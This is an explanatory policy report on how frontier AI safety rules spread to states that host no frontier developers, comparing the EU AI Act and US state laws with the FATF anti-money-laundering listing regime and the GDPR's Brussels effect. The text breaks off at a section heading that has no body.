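# How AI safety rules reach states that build no frontier models

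## Frontier safety rules and the states that host no frontier developer

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and policies aimed at severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people use them nearly everywhere, and governments that host none of the companies have begun to write rules for them too. Such a government has an awkward task because the models are built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

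A model acquires its abilities in training, and every product later built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues use sexual images of children as their example. Whether a model can make such images depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. A prosecutor in Nairobi or Lima can charge the person who made them but has no control over the training data.

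The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, thinks states that host no frontier developer should stop trying to regulate these companies and instead make rules for how people use the models domestically. He points to the repeated delays in the EU's AI law and calls its enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He adds that no treaty will bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI as a strategic matter. Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record cannot yet settle the question, because existing trackers list which AI laws a state has but not what duties those laws create, who they apply to, or how binding they are.

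A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. EU law uses a broader category, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Because "near the best" is hard to write into a statute, legislators mostly use a compute threshold, under which a rule applies once the developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

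A provider builds a model or system, and a deployer puts it to use. If a bank in Lagos runs its customer service on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider and the bank is a deployer. A Nigerian regulator can easily reach only the bank. Binding law creates duties that a state can enforce, unlike soft law (guidance, voluntary codes, national strategies). Frontier-risk provisions, which address severe risks from the most capable models, can appear in either but are more common in soft law. Of the general-purpose AI (GPAI) provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent are in binding law.

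### The source rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the rules that other states can borrow from. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation and a copyright policy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk": model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models too. The four duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, including reporting deadlines such as two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen days after harm to someone's health or property.

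The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many safety incidents there had been recently, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

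Meanwhile, the EU has softened other parts of the Act. The Council gave final approval to a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the package delays some compliance dates, simplifies the duties of smaller organisations and extends the restrictions on intimate deepfakes. Deployers of high-risk systems now do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mainly gained time. The Commission's powers over GPAI providers still took effect in August, but a state that modelled its law on the 2024 text has copied a version the EU has since revised.

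In the United States, Congress had passed no frontier AI statute by mid-2026, but three states had acted before it. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must publish a framework for managing risk, disclose how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

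New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March, it has the same thresholds and much of the same language as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

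Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its main duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law adds a mandatory yearly audit by an outside party, a kind of check that legislators in California and New York had considered but dropped. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law.

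The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's top tier would therefore cover about eighteen models and California's law three. Neither count measures danger directly. California's governor vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the big ones, but he then signed SB 53, which also has a size threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges the problem in a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a law of their own.

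The American laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years.

The last source is soft law. In 2023 the G7 governments launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues identify it as the first multilateral instrument to set its scope by what a system can do. It has no compute threshold and no penalties, but sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in their study belong to its group of Friends.

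Largely the same people influenced several of these texts. CSIS traces the compute threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which served as a benchmark for EU negotiators and most of the state bills. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the EU code and the expert report behind SB 53. CSIS found voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent". Developing states that adopt these rules are therefore mostly adopting text that others drafted for other regulators.

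### Four kinds of provision

Schwab and colleagues sort what states have written into four areas, which run roughly in the order of a model's life.

The first duty is risk assessment, which means examining dangers at the level of a system, a sector or a whole society, so checking whether an algorithm treated one loan applicant fairly does not count. The duty can fall on a developer before release, a deployer during use, or a public authority that monitors the market.

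Evaluation means measuring what a model does or checking whether claims about it hold. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (testers try to make the model misbehave) and audits. The provision must name who does the measuring and what they measure, so one that requires an annual audit without specifying what is audited does not qualify.

A legislature can ban a capability regardless of how it is used, ban a particular use, or ban a harmful result. The choice largely determines the monitoring and enforcement required. Someone must test for a banned capability before release, while enforcing a ban on a use means policing conduct. If the ban is on a result, the authorities must wait for the harm to occur.

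Incident reporting starts only after serious harm has happened, such as a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a grave violation of rights. The definition that Schwab and colleagues use excludes near misses, which is unfortunate because regulators can learn about a danger from a near miss before it causes serious harm.

### The receiving states

The twenty jurisdictions range from Germany to Kenya. By published estimates, no company based in any of them has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere come closest. On a composite score of factors such as economic weight, computing infrastructure and diplomatic reach, Kenya is lowest at 3.42 and France highest at 8.15.

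The developing states in the group are Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, and they are the harder cases. Richer states such as Germany, Japan and South Korea are a useful comparison because they also lack a frontier developer but have more money and staff to devote to a rule. Germany can also act through the EU, whose market frontier developers want to keep, while Kenya has no such bloc.

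According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample. This is surprising because these states have the least leverage.

### How policies spread

Political scientists study this question as policy diffusion, in which one state's policy choice changes the chance that another state makes the same choice. The standard account comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy. The rival explanation is that each government decided by itself. Two states can pass similar laws because the same thing happened to both. For example, chatbots arrived in Brazil and Kenya at about the same time, and each government might have reacted independently.

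Shared wording is harder to attribute to chance. The Illinois law follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. But the resemblance doesn't show why Illinois legislators used the template. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four possible mechanisms.

Coercion is pressure from a stronger party that changes a weaker state's incentives. The textbook case is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan with policy conditions. To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues would look for evidence that the IMF favoured the policy and that the countries adopting it depended heavily on IMF money.

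Competition spreads policies between economic equals. A government adopts a policy because its rivals for the same investors or export buyers have it. One study in the symposium found that developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, when their main competitors had already done so.

Learning occurs when a policy's results in one country change another government's view of what the policy does, and that government adopts it for this reason. For example, if countries that sold off state firms grew faster, and others sold theirs after seeing the growth figures, the second group learned. They may have drawn the wrong lesson, since Simmons and colleagues are clear that learning does not guarantee true beliefs. Learning also requires results, which are scarce for frontier AI rules. SB 53 has been in force for eleven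 months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four, while the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. A legislature that acted before 2026 had almost no results to learn from.

Emulation, or mimicry, means adopting a policy because respected states or expert bodies have it, whatever its results. For example, between 1950 and 1970 countries of every ideology and income level expanded mass schooling, which had become internationally accepted as the way to achieve growth and democracy.

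In practice these categories overlap. A finance ministry that follows IMF advice may be obeying a lender, deferring to the IMF's economists, or quite possibly both. Learning also overlaps with mimicry. Another study in the symposium, by Lee and Strang, found that rich countries cutting public-sector jobs gave great weight to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors did. These governments were responding to results, but they favored results that agreed with what they already believed.

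### Why a state adopted a rule, and whether the rule works

All four mechanisms concern why a state adopts a rule. Whether the rule works there is a separate question, and people often confuse the two, usually by treating a weak law as proof that the state copied it from elsewhere.

Simmons and colleagues cite a case that shows why this is a mistake. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in developed countries. Developing countries signed without the money to follow through. Simmons and colleagues attribute these ratifications to the pull of international norms and are reluctant to call them bad faith. They may well be right, but the spending figures alone could not show it, because a government that had studied the evidence carefully and sincerely wanted the programme would also have lacked the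 money.

An invented example, a duty to report serious AI incidents to a national office, gives the four combinations:

| | The rule works | The rule does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Officials see that reports abroad exposed real faults and adopt the duty. A staffed office acts on what it receives. | Officials see the same evidence and adopt the same duty. The office never gets engineers who can read the reports. |
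| **Mimicry** | Parliament adopts the duty because the EU has one. The office later gets staff and catches a serious fault. | Parliament adopts the duty because the EU has one. Nobody files a report and nobody asks for one. |

A law or agency that exists on paper but does not do its job has form without function, which development scholars call "isomorphic mimicry". The term is misleading because it suggests a motive when it describes a result. A government that learned from good evidence but then failed to hire engineers also has form without function.

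The two questions also call for different evidence. To establish motive, one looks at what the drafters read and cited, and at whether any results existed when they wrote. To assess results, one counts the reports received and the people available to read them, and checks what the office did next. A copied duty can produce good results because it gives a regulator the legal power to demand information, regardless of why Parliament voted for it.

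## Outside pressure: how anti-money-laundering rules spread

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. No state made it a crime until the United States did in 1986, and two decades later more than 170 states had. Menon (2023), in *From Crime Prevention to Norm Compliance*, found that most scholars explain this rapid spread by coercion and economic interest. The case is useful for studying how outsiders can push a state to adopt a law it did not ask for, and whether the law then has any effect.

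### From a standard to a price

The pressure starts with forty recommendations that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued in 1990, a year after the G7 governments set it up. Williams (2008), in *Governance, Security, and 'Development'*, sorts them into three areas. States should make laundering a crime, banks and similar firms should check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and governments should create regulators that supervise the firms and cooperate with their counterparts abroad. The recommendations are not binding. According to FATF (2022), in its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF has 39 members, mostly large economies, but 206 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations. Most of them did so through nine regional bodies and had no say when a small group of mainly rich governments wrote the text.

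FATF or a regional body then assesses each country. A team of experts examines the country's laws, visits it, and publishes two sets of grades, one for technical compliance (whether the required laws and institutions exist) and one for effectiveness (whether they work).

A country that does badly can end up on a public list. FATF's *grey list* (2026) defines a grey-listed country as one that has committed to fix its defects by agreed dates while FATF monitors it. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) explains that the black list is for countries that have done too little and are not cooperating. In June, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) put 22 jurisdictions on the grey list. Of the seven developing states in the sample that Schwab and colleagues studied, Kenya was the only one on it. At the end of October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire,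 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list.

Grey-listing does not legally restrict anyone's payments. The harm comes from banks, with some encouragement from their own governments. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carries the October notice in which the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider FATF's position on these countries when reviewing their risk policies.

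Suppose a coffee exporter in Nairobi is waiting for a payment from Chicago. Her bank has no direct access to the dollar system, so it keeps an account with a large correspondent bank in New York. Because Kenya is on the grey list, the New York bank has reason to ask more questions about each payment, and the fees from a small Kenyan bank may not cover the extra work. The New York bank can delay payments, charge more or close the account. The exporter complains to her bank, which complains to the finance ministry.

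The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement, and the complaint to the ministry is what changes the law. According to UCLA's summary of her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a listed country's banks lobby hard for new laws and regulations because foreign banks have cut back their lending.

### Sharman's study of three small states

In its first decade, FATF could do little about non-member states. In 2000 the G7 asked it to identify those that were resisting, and threatened to restrict financial transactions with them and to make support from the international lenders depend on their progress. Williams counts 29 states on that first list, while the political scientist J. C. Sharman counts 23. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF added recommendations on terrorist financing, and Western governments brought in the IMF and the World Bank, which had money to lend and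 counted nearly every country as a member. Development agencies justified the new work as good for development. Williams looked for evidence that laundering slows growth in poor countries, found very little, and concluded that the real motive was the security of rich countries.

In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), Sharman examined why developing states had adopted anti-money-laundering rules. He studied Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, three small island states with offshore financial centres. He combined interviews, surveys and workshops with a cost-benefit assessment, and found that the rules' costs outweighed their benefits in all three.

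Sharman concluded that learning from other countries' success with the rules played little or no part in these governments' decisions to adopt them. Sharman proposed that blacklisting first pushed a group of states into compliance. Once many states had the laws, others mimicked them because the laws had become part of what a respectable financial centre was supposed to have.

Competition helped spread the rules alongside mimicry. As Menon describes Sharman's later work, multinational financial firms came to use FATF ratings as a quick measure of a country's risk, so governments that wanted those firms had to seek good ratings. Menon counts this as coercion too, since the governments were acting to avoid capital flight. It is closer to competition as Simmons and colleagues use the term, though the two are hard to separate when the same body wrote the rules, graded the countries and threatened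 the ones that failed.

Sharman's inference from the rules' costs to governments' motives is weaker than it looks. A cost-benefit assessment is evidence only against the explanation that governments adopted the rules because they had correctly learned that the rules were worthwhile. Governments can also learn the wrong lesson, and to argue against that explanation Sharman has to rely on his interviews and surveys.

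The value of an anti-money-laundering rule also depends on whose benefits one counts. If Vanuatu stops a foreign fraudster from hiding money in its banks, most of the gain goes to victims abroad, so the rule might work quite well and still leave Vanuatu worse off. This supports Sharman's argument more than it weakens it, because even a government that understood the results perfectly would have had little reason to adopt the rule unless someone forced it to.

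Coercion by FATF does not explain every adopter. Singapore passed its first money-laundering law in 1989, a year before FATF published its recommendations. Menon reviewed 31 years of parliamentary debates there and found that the reasons politicians gave shifted from preventing crime in the early 1990s to complying with international norms by the 2010s.

Singapore can't have learned much from other countries' results either, because the world's oldest laundering law was only three years old. It may have decided for itself that it had a problem, or followed the UN drug convention of 1988, which had just put laundering on the international agenda. The parliamentary debates don't settle which. As Menon acknowledges, Singapore's ruling party has held a supermajority since independence, and speeches in parliament mostly justify decisions the government has already made.

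Sharman seems to be right about learning, at least for small offshore centres that acted after 2000. His sequence is a poorer guide to early adopters and to states big enough to resist. In China, for example, the recommendation that banks look harder at politicians' accounts clashed with the custom of protecting the privacy of the Communist Party's elite.

### What a listing costs

Sharman's sequence requires the lists to hurt, or at least requires governments to believe that they do. Economists disagree about how much they hurt.

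Some estimates of grey-listing's effect are very high. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, written for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning and found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* puts the average fall at 7.6 percent of GDP. It also reports an analysis of interbank payment messages from 2004 to 2014, in which payments into listed countries fell by up to 10 percent and payments out did not clearly change.

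Lagarda and Verastegui describe two other studies, one of 38 tax havens and one of 126 countries, that found no consistent effect of listing on international banking. They think this is partly because annual data blur whatever happens in the weeks after a listing. The effect of listing is also hard to separate from that of weak institutions, because FATF lists countries that have them, and they put off investors anyway.

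Their own study, for the Inter-American Development Bank, uses two methods to try to get around this. The first compares the money flowing into a country around the time of its listing with an estimate of what would have flowed in otherwise, using an algorithm to choose which economic conditions to control for. By this method, inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The second looks for a sudden break on the day FATF publishes its decision, and showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of the damage seems to come earlier, during the evaluation.

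The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies and on countries more open to trade. Coming off the grey list restored only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows, probably because foreign banks that have closed correspondent accounts are slow to open new ones. If this is right, a grey-listed country's inflows stay lower for years after it has done what FATF asked.

The second method is more convincing, since few other things that affect investment would happen on the same day. But Lagarda and Verastegui point to recent work in which the estimates changed with the choice of countries and the definition of a listing. Banks can also buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialist firms. These are more informative than a list of countries, which is a reason to expect a modest effect. A figure near 2 percent of quarterly GDP seems more believable than 7.6 percent of GDP.

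The spread of the rules depends less on the exact figure than on what finance ministers believe. A minister who expects a listing to cut the country's banks off from foreign money will send a bill to parliament whether or not economists agree on the size of the effect.

### Compliance on paper and in practice

Morse replies to the sceptics that a law passed under pressure may still work. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that international banks moved resources away from listed states and that the listings significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. The summary of her later book claims more, citing "deep and significant compliance improvements".

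FATF's own figures support the claim about laws. In its 2022 stocktake, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the forty recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of countries comply or largely comply with the most basic duty, making laundering a crime.

Most countries score poorly on effectiveness. Of the 120 countries assessed by the end of 2021, 97 percent had low or moderate grades for preventing laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Only a tenth had effective supervision. While 52 percent had adequate laws for revealing who really owns a company, only 9 percent were substantially effective at doing so. Prosecutions for laundering were rare in most countries, and the authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime. FATF itself complains that many countries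 take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws and don't focus on results.

These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. FATF updated a country's technical compliance grades at each follow-up review, but the effectiveness grades date from the original evaluation, which could be eight years old. A country that passed a law in 2016 and had it working by 2020 might get credit only for the law. Even so, old grades can hardly explain a gap as large as 52 percent against 9 percent.

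Wealthy countries also have compliance problems. FATF reports that more than 80 percent of its own members understood and responded to their risks well, against 19 percent of the countries that belong only to regional bodies. But when researchers tested whether banks screen their customers as the law requires, wealthy countries were among the worst, according to Nershi. In Switzerland, which helped found FATF without pressure from a blacklist, a leak from HSBC's Swiss arm showed that bankers had helped clients hide more than €180 billion from tax authorities.

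Pressure seems to produce the changes that assessors can easily check. An assessor can read a statute in an afternoon, but needs much longer to find out whether a bank in a provincial town asks customers where their money came from. A finance ministry that wants its country off the list quickly will naturally start with the statute. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while doing them real economic harm.

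FATF has noticed the problem and is giving more weight to effectiveness in its fifth round of evaluations, now under way. According to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, FATF found in 2025 that nearly 70 percent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing. Many of these jurisdictions will have the law Morse counted.

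Morse is right that listing a country leads it to change its laws, which at least gives prosecutors a crime to charge. But Morse's article and the economists' studies don't show whether listing reduces laundering, because they measure laws or flows of money. Lagarda and Verastegui say outright that their findings are not about reducing laundering.

### Whether frontier AI has such a lever

AI has a standard of sorts in the G7's Hiroshima code, but no comparable system for enforcing it. No organization assesses whether a state such as Peru has implemented the code, or publishes a list of states that have not. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects answers about the code, but only from companies that volunteer them. A government therefore loses no trade or finance by ignoring frontier risk. No outside power is known to have threatened Kenya or Nigeria over frontier risk, so FATF-style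 coercion is a poor explanation for their demanding drafts.

Powerful states also have less reason to create this kind of pressure over AI. Laundered money goes wherever banks are most careless, so one small country with lax rules can undermine everyone else's. But as long as companies train frontier models in the United States and China, Kenya's lack of a frontier AI law does little harm to the United States or the European Union. That would change if developers began moving their training to countries with cheap electricity and no AI rules.

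Chips are the exception, because a careless buyer can pass them on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. Data-centre operators could buy more if they met security standards, and governments could raise their caps by aligning their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The framework also restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

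This was the closest that AI has come to FATF's method, with a standard, a grading of countries and a penalty for a bad grade. In May 2025, before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Later chip export approvals, including those in November 2025 for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, came with security and reporting conditions. These conditions are relevant to frontier risk because they make it harder to steal a dangerous model or divert the chips that could train one. But under the published terms, the host government did not have to test models, require incident reports or pass any AI safety law.

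American trade pressure mostly discourages regulation. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminate against US companies. The trade agreement that the United States signed with Malaysia in October rules out discriminatory digital services taxes and bars Malaysia from demanding source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business.

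None of these measures was aimed at frontier-risk provisions, but they could still discourage governments from adopting such provisions. A ministry drafting an AI law has to guess what Washington will call discrimination, and a duty that applies only to the most capable models will fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies. The clause on source code might also limit inspections. A regulator can test a model's answers through the same interface customers use, but a developer could invoke such a clause to refuse a closer inspection. A trade lawyer could argue either way on whether a model's weights count as source code or proprietary technology.

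The American example may matter as much as the threats. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) note in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* that the US federal government loosened its already weak AI rules in 2025. They suggest this may have contributed to the delays in Europe.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization for governments to join. Gallo and colleagues describe it as an attempt to lead the international coordination of AI regulation. The proposal is a push towards some kind of rules, but it contained no assessments or penalties for states and no duties for frontier developers.

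China's influence could grow through science. Gallo and colleagues used nearly two million AI papers to find which countries collaborate with and cite each other more than chance would predict. Brazil has been moving closer to China, and India has been moving closer to China and away from the United States. The United States still had significant research ties with 46 countries in the five years to 2021, compared with China's 17. But it is hard to see these ties as pressure over rules, because a Brazilian laboratory that publishes with colleagues in Shanghai gives the Chinese government no obvious influence over Brazilian legislation.

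EU accession is the only form of outside pressure that clearly pushes states towards frontier-risk provisions. A country that wants to join, such as Serbia, must adopt the whole body of EU law, which now includes the AI Act and its duties for models with systemic risk. But only European states can apply, so accession gives the EU no influence over Kenya or Brazil. EU aid reaches such countries, and some of it pays for advice and training on digital policy. That helps a government that already wants an AI law, but the EU is not known to withhold aid from one that doesn't. Outside Europe, the EU's influence depends mainly on access to its market, including adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely to countries that protect it well enough.

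## Market access: data protection law and the reach of the EU AI Act

A company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million consumers has to follow EU rules, wherever it is based. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's resulting influence over the rest of the world the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when companies follow an EU rule in every market because keeping several versions of a product would cost more, and de jure when other governments adopt the rule in their own law.

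Companies don't always extend an EU rule to other markets. When the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put it on iPhones worldwide in 2023, since making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. When another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple did so only in the EU, because changing a software setting by country costs very little.

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* sets out Bradford's conditions for the de facto form. The EU market must be large, and the EU must have the expertise to write rules and the power to impose them. The rules must be strict enough that a company following them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. The target must be inelastic, which roughly means that producers can't escape the rule by taking their business elsewhere. Consumer markets are inelastic because European consumers stay in Europe,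 whereas a bank can move a trading desk abroad. Finally, the product must be non-divisible. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) explains that this means a company cannot supply Europe separately, or finds this so costly that it prefers to apply the EU standard everywhere.

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both forms from the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies. For example, a Kenyan company that screens job applicants for an employer in Berlin must obey the AI Act for that work, whatever Kenyan law requires. But applicants for jobs in Nairobi gain nothing from this unless the company chooses to treat them the same way or Kenya passes a law of its own.

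### The spread of data protection laws

The standard example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets organisations use personal data only on certain legal grounds, gives people the right to see and delete the data held about them, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Crum, companies including Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide, and it inspired other laws, including Brazil's data protection law and California's 2018 privacy act.

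Data protection laws are much older than the GDPR. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, Greenleaf counts 172 countries with such laws by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year adopted them over those 52 years, but the average since 2020 has been 5.4. In *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey give a lower total, probably because their directory lists only comprehensive laws.

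At 5.4 countries a year, around 28 have adopted a data protection law since the start of 2020, so more than 140 already had one by then. Many of those earlier laws predate the GDPR, though some may have been influenced by a 1995 EU directive that restricted the transfer of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. The faster pace since 2020 is consistent with the GDPR encouraging imitation, but also with governments reacting separately to smartphones and online lending.

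Few countries still lack a data privacy law. Twelve enacted their first in 2023 and 2024, and Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. The European Commission has proposed significant changes to the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Countries that copied the GDPR may therefore soon have an older version than the EU does.

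Later laws tend to follow the GDPR's duties more closely than its penalties. ITIF, a Washington advocacy body whose Center for Data Innovation campaigns for lighter rules on data, says in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 borrowed heavily from the GDPR. But the Kenyan act caps administrative fines at 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is lower. A fine that size would matter little to a company as large as Google. The GDPR's cap is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. Brazil's law caps fines at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation.

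### What an adequacy decision is worth

Adequacy decisions give other governments a reason to copy the GDPR. The European Commission can issue one if it finds a country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, companies that send personal data there usually have to rely on contracts that protect it. A German retailer that wants a call centre in Nairobi to handle customer complaints must sign standard clauses with it and check whether Kenyan law undermines them. If the retailer chooses a call centre in Buenos Aires, it can skip both steps, because Argentina has an adequacy decision.

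Adequacy decisions seem to increase trade. ITIF cites a study in which digital trade rose by up to 14 percent in countries with adequacy decisions, equivalent to a fall in trade costs of up to 9 percent. Some of the gain came from trade among those countries.

Few developing countries have received an EU adequacy decision. By ITIF's count, sixteen decisions were in operation in January 2026, and Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South that had one. India, Kenya and South Africa had all passed GDPR-style laws without getting a decision. The Commission had published a draft decision in Brazil's favour in September 2025. Even rich countries have had to negotiate. Japan already had a data protection law but had to add supplementary rules for data from Europe.

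ITIF calls this "regulatory imperialism". The EU supported Kenya's bill and later held the law up as a model, yet it has not given Kenya an adequacy decision, the main commercial benefit of having such a law. Adequacy resembles the FATF blacklist in that a stronger party grades a country's law and attaches an economic consequence to the grade. But a country without an adequacy decision is in the same position as most of the world, while a blacklisted country is worse off than its neighbours. In Simmons and colleagues' terms, adequacy looks more like competition, at least when a government wants it because its rivals for outsourcing work have it.

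The hope of an EU adequacy decision is also only part of the reason for the laws. When Kenya's parliament voted in 2019, no sub-Saharan country had ever received one, so the government had little reason to expect one soon. Kenya had a strong domestic reason to act, because the government was collecting fingerprints for a national identity register and campaigners were challenging it in court over the lack of a data protection law.

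### What happened after the laws passed

Countries usually began enforcing their data protection laws years after passing them. South Africa's parliament passed its law in 2013, but the main duties became enforceable only in 2021. India passed its law in 2023 and in 2025 issued the rules needed to bring it into force. Ecuador's law dates from 2021 and Indonesia's from 2022, and IAPP lists both among the countries that have only recently set up an agency to interpret and enforce their laws.

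The first penalties were mostly small. Brazil passed its law in 2018, and its data protection authority issued its first fine in July 2023, against a small telemarketing company, for 14,400 reais (about $3,000). That month South Africa's regulator fined the country's justice ministry 5 million rand for failures connected with a cyberattack.

Regulators and courts have since acted against much larger companies. In February 2025 Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million, and they later settled. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to delete the biometric data it had collected by scanning Kenyans' eyes in return for cryptocurrency. The court relied partly on Worldcoin's failure to carry out a proper impact assessment before it began. Kenya's requirement for this assessment closely follows a provision of the GDPR, so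 at least one copied clause has been enforced there. But these prominent cases are poor evidence of how an ordinary clinic or moneylender treats personal data.

In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection authority asked it to wait, but it went ahead with the same practice in Brazil. In early July Brazil's data protection authority ordered it to stop and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

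The de facto Brussels effect failed here, because Meta gave Europeans a protection that it did not extend to Brazilians. The de jure effect did work, through a Brazilian law modelled partly on the GDPR and an authority willing to use it. Together they changed how Meta collected training data. The authority's first fine, a year earlier, had been about $3,000, which gave little indication of what it could do.

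### The costs of copying

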